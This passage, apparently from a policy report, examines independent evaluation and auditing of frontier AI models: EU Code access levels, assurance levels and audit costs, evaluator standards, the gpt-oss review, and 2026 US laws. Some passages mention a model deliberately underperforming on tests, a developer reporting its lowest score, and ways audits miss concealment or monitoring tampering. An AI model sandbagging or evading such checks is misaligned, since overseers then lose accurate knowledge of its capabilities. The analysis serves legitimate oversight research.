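The sorting has two steps. A government first identifies who is capable of writing the test, then decides which of them should, considering who would be fastest and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the government also considers whether anyone would notice a test that didn't work, and how soon.

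One example is a test of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon from public information. The proposed method is a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The information isn't classified, so nobody needs a security clearance. The work takes knowledge of biology but little programming. Ordinary access to the model is enough unless the developer plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because attackers could then retrain it. The example also assumes that the study would be fairly cheap, which is doubtful because such studies have to recruit and supervise participants. Even so, an institute, a university, a non-profit such as SecureBio and the developer could all pass the first step.

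In the second step, the scale of the possible harm is a reason not to leave the work to the developer alone. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. But they think government institutes should themselves write the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model.

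The criteria have no weights, and the paper acknowledges that they are not a detailed algorithm. Urgency and independence will often conflict, because the developer already has the model and can start testing first. Writing a test is also hard to separate from running it, because some elicitation methods have to be worked out on the particular model. The people who write the test may therefore need as much access as the people who run it.

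### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

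Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is for a signatory that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

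To count as qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer chooses the evaluator and first decides whether an exception applies, then must justify its decisions in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

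Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignored the Code's rules on evaluators would not be fined for that alone, but it would have to persuade the Commission that it had met its legal duties in some other way.

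These powers give European evaluators something like the regulator that backed Gujarat's pollution auditors. But the Commission would have to decide what counts as a breach, and some of the Code's wording makes that difficult. For example, the Code requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative".

### What "appropriate" access could mean

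*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of three access levels. It distinguishes three things a developer can give evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the model | The model's answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters that the evaluator can switch off | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each word | Also a full view of the model's internal calculations, with the ability to change them |
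| Information | Topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; safeguards; statements about internal test results | Also detailed test methods and settings | Also the make-up of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Phrase in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

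The probabilities available at Level 2 can reveal dangerous answers that repeated questioning misses. If a model would give the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question in 3% of attempts, an evaluator who asks 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it (0.97²⁰). An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities sees the 3% in a single run. The advantage is smaller if the answer is long or the model reasons at length first, because many different word sequences can then lead to a correct answer.

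A model may fail a test because its safety training makes it refuse, even though it has the necessary knowledge. An evaluator who trains it further on suitable examples can better estimate what an attacker could achieve. At Level 3, evaluators can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

Deeper access creates risks for developers. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out parts of a commercial model's design, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own computers, giving each account only the access the evaluator needs, and recording what evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues mention a system that protects the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's institute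 have tried it, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Developers have often given evaluators much less time than the scale requires. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. A year later, SecureBio had four days with Astra, also far less than 20 business days, although one evaluator's short access does not establish a breach. During a longer test period, however, the developer may change the model so much that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

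The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the Code, based on what developers were publicly known to have provided. This makes the standard partly circular, because if "best practice" means what developers generally accept, they can keep the requirement low by all offering little access. The researchers suggest Level 3 when a deployment decision depends on the result, as in any readiness evaluation before a release. However, they knew of no outside evaluator who had received Level 3 access to a closed commercial model. They considered Level 2 clearly achievable for developers.

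### How much an audit can assure

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an evaluator's report, such as hospitals and insurers, know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements, and tests through its ordinary interface | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
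| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence, including reruns of some internal tests | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion unknown even to experts | Several million dollars a year |

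The invented developer whose model solved 17 of 40 hacking tasks could have run the test five times and reported the lowest score. An AAL-1 auditor, who largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, would probably miss this. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the tests and might notice that the model usually did better. Finding a stronger model that the developer had trained in secret and used only internally would probably require AAL-3, which involves checking how the company uses its computing power.

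The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They describe AAL-1 as the best of existing practice, but acknowledge that such limited work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4, which they intend for checking international agreements, in late 2027. They stress that these dates and the costs in the table are very uncertain.

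The levels would be most useful to readers if each report also stated when its conclusions expire, since a developer may change a model's filters a month after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true.

### The evaluators' own standard

Both of these scales describe what developers should give outsiders, but evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's invitation to its public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announced a forthcoming standard and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and other groups. The standard, AEF-1, came out in 2025 and sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

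SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard's main requirements:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. If its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which. Payment never depends on the result, and no developer may control its research.
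- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own reports. Developers see a report in advance so that they can point out confidential information.
- **Methods and results.** It discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, which versions of the model it had and for how long.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds details that could help someone cause harm, as well as protected commercial secrets. A developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any omissions affect its conclusions.

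Under AEF-1, SecureBio told readers about its shortened access to Astra, but it could not make OpenAI provide more time. An evaluator that has adopted the standard can refuse a poor arrangement or report it, but refusing may leave the public with no outside test.

AEF-1 also allows an evaluator to accept money from the company it tests, as long as the evaluator discloses the payment. The stricter Gujarat reforms ended direct payment. Disclosure helps readers discount a report, but the evaluator still wants another contract.

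SecureBio follows additional rules, several of which would have prevented the trouble over FrontierMath. It keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. Developers get overall scores, not results for each task, so they can't tell which tasks to work on. They may not train on any of the tasks and do not receive solutions to the private ones. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can search for leaked copies, and publishes corrections if it finds a mistake in a report.

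Many of the same people worked on these rules. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio contributed to AEF-1 and to the work on who should develop evaluations. Aidan Homewood of GovAI contributed to AEF-1, the access levels and the assurance levels. This overlap probably helped keep the proposals consistent, and few other people had the experience. But evaluators gain work and influence from rules that call for more evaluation, so developers and governments have good reason to examine the details.

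### Guides from industry and government

In August 2025, developers published their view through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. In its account, internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, and outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate", so the developer keeps the main role. AEF-1, by contrast, starts from the evaluator's freedom to choose methods and draw conclusions. An assessment that only confirms a company's claims could miss a risk that the company never considered.

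The government institutes' guide, *Best Practice* (2026), is more practical. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the guide to July 24.

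Under the guide, an evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, then defines exactly what it should measure, and only then looks for a suitable benchmark. The evaluator should read some of the questions and check that the best models have not already mastered them. When comparing models, the evaluator should always use the same scoring rules, but may write different prompts for each model if the aim is to find the most each can do. Anyone who adjusts the prompts or the rubric should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

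This advice is sound, but the guide covers only ready-made tests that software can grade. It doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, most tests of models that act on their own, and human uplift studies, although developers' decisions about dangerous capabilities often depend on these. The institutes may cover them later, but chose automated tests first because new evaluators are likely to start with those.

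Members of the network have also published separate advice. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, including enough detail for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute still wants evaluators to withhold dangerous material and anything that would let developers train for the test. France's institute has advised evaluators with little time or money to start with what matters to the decision at hand.

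The American member has no mandate to turn such advice into binding rules. NIST, the US standards agency, says the commerce secretary told its AI centre in June 2025 to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the EU's AI Office | The European Commission, indirectly through the AI Act |
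| Access levels | Charnock and colleagues | Nobody, unless a regulator or a contract adopts them |
| Assurance levels | Brundage and colleagues | Nobody, unless a regulator, insurer or customer requires one |
| AEF-1 | Members of the AI Evaluator Forum | The evaluators that adopt it |
| Industry report | Frontier Model Forum | Nobody; each company decides what is appropriate |
| Government institutes' guide | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nobody, unless a government makes it a condition of a contract |

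### A review of OpenAI's open-weight tests

In the summer of 2025, METR took part in a review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models OpenAI was preparing to release with weights anyone could download. METR ran no tests of its own. After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't add a filter, block a user or take the model back, so OpenAI had to estimate what an attacker could do after retraining the models.

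To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. After testing it, they concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold in either area.

OpenAI then asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. According to the gpt-oss system card, the reviewers received a draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

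Several of the accepted changes dealt with ProtocolQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI added more training material on such mistakes and a similar new test whose questions had not leaked. It also reported refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. In other changes, OpenAI showed how scores rose with more attempts and described the money and skills the researchers assumed an attacker would have.

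OpenAI refused to drop ProtocolQA from the tests that informed its decision. The reviewers had objected that it measured real laboratory work imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that it still gave a useful signal and allowed comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI only partly adopted a recommendation to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best. It tried this on some tests and found little improvement. It also declined to set stricter thresholds for open-weight models or to run trials with human participants.

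The last refusal is the most important, because Thurnherr and her co-authors suggested a human trial for this kind of biological risk, and a mistake about an open-weight model can't be undone. The trial would have taken time and money and might not have changed the conclusion, but OpenAI decided on its own that it didn't need one.

The review improved the tests before the release, early enough to affect the decision. OpenAI also published what it had refused, so other experts could judge its reasons. But the reviewers assessed only the method, and had to trust that OpenAI had carried out the tests as described.

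### Accreditation

No accrediting body had certified that METR or the other reviewers were competent to do this work. OpenAI chose them for their reputation. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different grades and endorsements for specialities such as biology, but none existed yet. Their timetable depended on such a programme, because they expected accredited organisations to carry out AAL-2 audits, which they hoped would be feasible within months.

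Other fields have an established system for checking testing laboratories. Under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard, a national accreditation body sends assessors to examine a laboratory's methods and watch its staff work. It then accredits the laboratory for specific tests, returns at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

Such a system would add several requirements that AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it, lacks. An outsider would check the evaluator's claims about itself. The evaluator would have to show that its method suited its purpose and estimate the uncertainty of its results, so if it reported a score of 17 out of 40 tasks, it would also have to give the range of 29% to 58%. It would have to compare its results with those of other evaluators where possible. If it found a fault in its work, it would have to consider the effect on earlier results and, where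 necessary, tell its customers. Nobody had a duty to do this when FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified turned out to contain errors. The customer would usually be the developer, however, so a hospital that had relied on the score might not be told.

Accreditation would not make an evaluator fully independent. The standard requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality, including commercial pressure, but a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify, and a client can still choose and pay an outside one. Accreditation also works best with stable methods, and an accredited method for testing AI could be out of date before the assessors' next visit. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can give different outputs because of a new version, a changed setting or chance, so evaluators have to keep repeating their tests.

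The assessors would also need agreed methods, and some work on these has begun. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* describes a new body that plans to turn international standards into public specifications, so that companies can give their customers verifiable evidence about their AI systems. The institutes' guide could be another starting point, at least for automated tests.

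Accreditation could also keep out newcomers if it were expensive or if established evaluators controlled it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments publish clear steps towards accreditation and treat it as an official endorsement, so evaluators without it could continue to work.

### Who pays the evaluators

Even a competent evaluator can have funding that compromises its independence. METR says it is funded by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It takes no fees from developers, so it could lose access to models over an unwelcome result, but not income.

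Few evaluators can rely on donors to this extent. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, and Epoch AI took a commission to test a Google model. A for-profit evaluator such as Vals AI must also find customers or investors, and vendors of AI products have a reason to pay for a favourable comparison. Its results may still be accurate, and a company that sells evaluations to many law firms may be less dependent than a non-profit with one large donor.

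Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes separating payment from individual tests by having frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money.

The cost would be modest for large companies. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and every model gets an AAL-1 audit. At $300,000 to $600,000 each, the 20 audits would cost $6 million to $12 million, or $1.2 million to $2.4 million per developer. At AAL-2 prices, the 20 audits would cost $20 million or more.

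A common fund would prevent a developer from ending payments to an evaluator that embarrassed it. But if an industry body chose which evaluators to pay, developers could still collectively favour lenient ones. As in Gujarat, someone outside the industry would have to assign the work.

A common fund would still leave developers in control of access. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that a government institute negotiate access for evaluators, which would also allow the institute to see the contracts and check that the tests covered the right risks. Evaluators paid from a common fund, with access arranged by a public body, would have much less reason to fear displeasing a developer. In Europe, the Commission could strengthen this arrangement by treating a refusal of adequate access as a breach of the AI Act.

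## Laws and voluntary accords on independent audits, 2026

No US federal law gives a regulator the kind of powers over frontier models that the European Commission has. In 2026 the president and two states made rules on who may check these models, and members of Congress proposed more. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but won't license the auditors. California will register auditors and let developers decide whether to hire them.

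### Up to 30 days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests used for that decision are classified.

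The order gave several agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model meets the threshold, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the time that SecureBio's voluntary standard describes as often necessary. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also comply.

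*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) described the 30 days as a review before release. Under the order, this period runs up to the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The government could therefore see a model before its first limited release, which may come some time before the public can use it.

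The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also bars using this part to create a compulsory licence or permit. A developer could refuse to take part, or release a model that worried the NSA, without breaching the order.

Mitchell reported that on May 21 Trump postponed signing an earlier, apparently broader draft because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

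### Illinois requires an annual audit

On July 6, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that audits begin a year later. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

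Under the Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the act, including whether it has followed its own framework, but doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

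If the act had applied in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic would have had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days, which it did anyway. The next auditor would have checked the company against the weaker policy. An audit can reveal that a developer has quietly broken its own rules, but it does little to stop the developer from openly changing them.

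Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to copy the documents or take notes. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, describe the evidence and declare conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign the report.

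The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details. But the act protects any unredacted copy the officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

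A bad report does not stop a release. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Private citizens can't sue under the act. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

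### California registers auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9. The first, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, anyone must register before selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

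To register, auditors describe their services, list their certifications and explain their procedures and the standards they use. The agency does not examine their competence before listing them, and must state on the register that a listing is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore much weaker evidence of competence than accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, for which assessors watch a laboratory at work.

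Under the law, anyone can report misconduct, and an audit firm may not punish an employee for doing so. The agency can investigate a complaint, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must keep the evidence behind each result for at least ten years. The audited company gets the audit report, but the law does not require the company to publish it or give it to the state.

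As the bill moved through the legislature, its limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. In the signed version, the ban on seeking or accepting one applies to individual auditors only while they are working on the audit. The law still bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

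The other law comes closer to accreditation. It allows the same agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for choosing them and the procedure for suspending them. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, so the state can question a test before a verifier relies on it.

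No developer has to hire one of these verifiers. The main legal incentive to do so is that an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could show a jury a good audit, but an injured patient could still argue that the product was unsafe.

Under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Removing the presumption reduced that danger but also left developers with much less reason to seek certification.

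### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had not fully accepted the EU's Code of Practice. But a company that chose an undemanding auditor, or stopped using auditors, would face no legal penalty under the accord.

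### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with four other members of the House. According to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would require "large" developers to publish safety frameworks and have annual independent audits. These developers have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years and earned more than $50 million. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need an assessment by a federally licensed verifier at least every six months.

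The developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's findings, and the verifier would then have seven days to comment on the response. A report would go to a federal under secretary within 30 days. This process would create a written record of disagreements like the one between METR and Anthropic over automated research, and an official outside the company would receive it.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last about 45 days, and a final one generally up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

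Licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits. People could sue over a death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, but apparently not over carelessness. Immunity might encourage small non-profits to take on work they couldn't insure. It would also remove one of the few financial reasons for a verifier to be careful when its client would prefer a quick approval.

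Under the proposal, states could no longer create new duties for developers on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The effect on Illinois's existing audit rule depends on the final wording, but the sponsors want a single national standard. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed in September that the bill had gone to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no action since. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Other federal proposals include the American AI Security Act and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell.

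| | Who writes the criteria | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who licenses the auditor | Who sees the report | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The NSA's director, using classified tests | The government does the testing; developers volunteer | Nobody | The government, which shares results "as appropriate" | Nothing compulsory |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in its own framework | The developer | Nobody | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | Fines, if the developer broke the act |
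| California AB 1405 | The auditor, using recognised standards where they exist | Any company that wants or needs an audit | The state registers auditors without endorsing them | The audited company | The state can remove a bad auditor; no new penalty for the audited company |
| California SB 813 | The verifier proposes methods; the state sets criteria for verifiers | Any company that wants an assessment | The state designates verifiers | No rule for single assessments; the state gets a yearly report on methods and funding | The state can suspend a bad verifier; no new penalty for the developer |
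| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer for its framework; the government for licences | Developers would have to arrange audits and, if very large, use licensed verifiers | A federal under secretary | The government in full; the public with redactions | Daily fines; suspension of a model in an emergency |

### May an auditor sell the developer training data?

None of the three state laws expressly mentions auditors that sell training data. How each law treats them depends on its more general conflict-of-interest wording, which differs from law to law.

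In Illinois, a developer may not hire an auditor if either company "has a financial interest in the other party", and Latham & Watkins confirm that the signed act keeps this rule. The text does not define a financial interest, but owning shares must count, so Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would prevent Scale AI from auditing Meta. Carahsoft's summary mentions only an auditor's interest in the developer, so it leaves out cases like this one, where the developer owns part of the auditor.

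It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that sells data to the developer. Google owned no part of Scale AI but provided $150 million of its revenue in 2024. Scale AI could audit Google if "financial interest" means only shares, loans and similar investments, but not if it also includes valuable contracts. The sentence after the ban supports the broader reading, because it expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor "for its services". The legislature would hardly have needed to permit this if the ban covered only investments, although the sentence also serves to ban fees that depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) takes the broader view, reading the clause as barring any financial interest other than payment for the service. A court or the attorney general may have to decide.

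California's AB 1405 is stricter about business ties. It bars auditors from auditing a company if they have a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that a reasonable person would expect to compromise their independence. A data supplier with $150 million in yearly sales to a developer would have trouble meeting this standard as the developer's auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit would cost about $1 million, so the supplier would be risking yearly sales worth 150 times its audit fee. An auditor whose only tie to the developer was a small, finished contract might qualify.

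The same law bars auditors from evaluating their own work. A supplier that wrote the rubrics a developer used to check for dangerous answers, for example, could not audit those checks. If the supplier had sold only legal training data, whether it could audit them would depend on the rule on business relationships.

Licensed accountants can satisfy these independence rules by following their profession's standards and the state's accountancy law, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accounting firms follow two sets of rules. It also means that whether a firm counts as independent when it sells other services to a developer depends on a code written for accountants, who have much less experience than the data industry with how practice material can distort a test.

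SB 813 has the weakest wording on conflicts of interest. The agency must consider whether a verifier manages conflicts, including by "ensuring financial relationships do not impact" its judgement. The verifier must also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which does not cover financial dependence. A data supplier could argue that separating its sales and audit departments was enough to comply. The agency can settle this when it writes detailed criteria.

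The federal executive order does not address whether agencies may hire companies to help with their tests, as the US AI Safety Institute did with Scale AI in 2025, so it has no rule on what such companies may sell. PolicyRisk summarises the licence in the federal FRONTIER Act as requiring "independence from the AI industry". Taken literally, this would exclude any company that depends on developers for its income, perhaps including some evaluators that charge them fees.

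A larger gap is that these state rules cover audits, while data suppliers mostly publish rankings and run tests. Publishing a leaderboard does not involve checking whether a company's controls comply with state law, so the publisher would not have to register in California. Illinois requires a developer to summarise how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but its ban on financial interests applies only to the annual auditor. Scale AI could keep ranking its customers' models, and a developer could cite the results at a launch, without breaking either state's rules on auditors.

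### The developer still chooses the auditor

The Illinois measure and SB 813 both ban fees that depend on the audit's result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace an auditor the next year for writing a critical one. The reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest stopped clients from choosing and paying their own auditors, and no state law discussed here does that.

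The Illinois audit clause does not limit how many years in a row a firm can audit the same company, whereas the failed system in Gujarat allowed a firm to audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years. The clause also does not provide for a second auditor to repeat part of the work. California has the power to remove auditors, but a similar power held by Gujarat's pollution board did not prevent false reports.

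The laws could still improve on current practice. Outside reviewers of frontier developers have relied on contracts for access, but Illinois gives auditors a legal claim to the evidence. A developer must also publish its reasons for redacting a report. These rules will reveal some omissions, but readers won't be able to tell whether a stricter auditor would have found more.

### Objections to these rules, and what supporters answer

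The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, accepts in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that reliable tests remain "notoriously difficult" to build, that how people will use or misuse a system is hard to predict, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law can make audits compulsory before anyone knows how to do them well. Illinois partly avoids this problem by asking for a check of procedures, which reveals less about the model.

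The process of writing the criteria also leaves room for capture, in which an industry gains control over the body meant to oversee it. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and rival companies may keep an eye on each other, but the companies share an interest in cheap, undemanding audits. Evaluators also have interests of their own. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", and the law does not guarantee them places in the working groups.

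Audit rules can also shut out competitors. That risk seems small for developers large enough to be covered by these laws. Three annual audits at $1 million each would equal 0.3% of the $1 billion a company must have spent over three years before the FRONTIER Act would cover it. The barrier may be higher for new audit firms. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety specialists, and only a few dozen organisations worldwide test these models. Large accounting firms can hire such specialists more easily than a university group can set up an audit business. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

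Many ordinary harms fall outside the audits. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to 60 patients on 60 different days, no single incident would reach that level. Discrimination in hiring or lending would not count either, however many people it affected. California's laws are broader because they can apply to any AI system, but they do not require anyone to check for discrimination.

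The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say its narrow focus is deliberate. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argues that a few companies build the most powerful models and that smaller firms should not carry the same burden. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but wants something that can pass, with more protections to follow. His argument is reasonable if those protections follow, but without them the federal bill could prevent states from adding new audit duties for catastrophic risks while doing little about other harms.

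Supporters of California's bills made a similar case for starting with institutions. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, called AB 1405 and SB 813 complementary parts of a durable framework. CIO Dive reported that Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, argued that AI needed more oversight as the public learned about its risks. A register and a set of designated verifiers would be ready if the state later decided to require audits.

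Developers have accepted independent audits in principle. Amodei has called for legislation on testing and auditing, and six companies agreed to external auditors in the White House Accord. Their support does not show that the audits will be demanding, since a large developer can afford the fees and may prefer one predictable national rule to several state ones.

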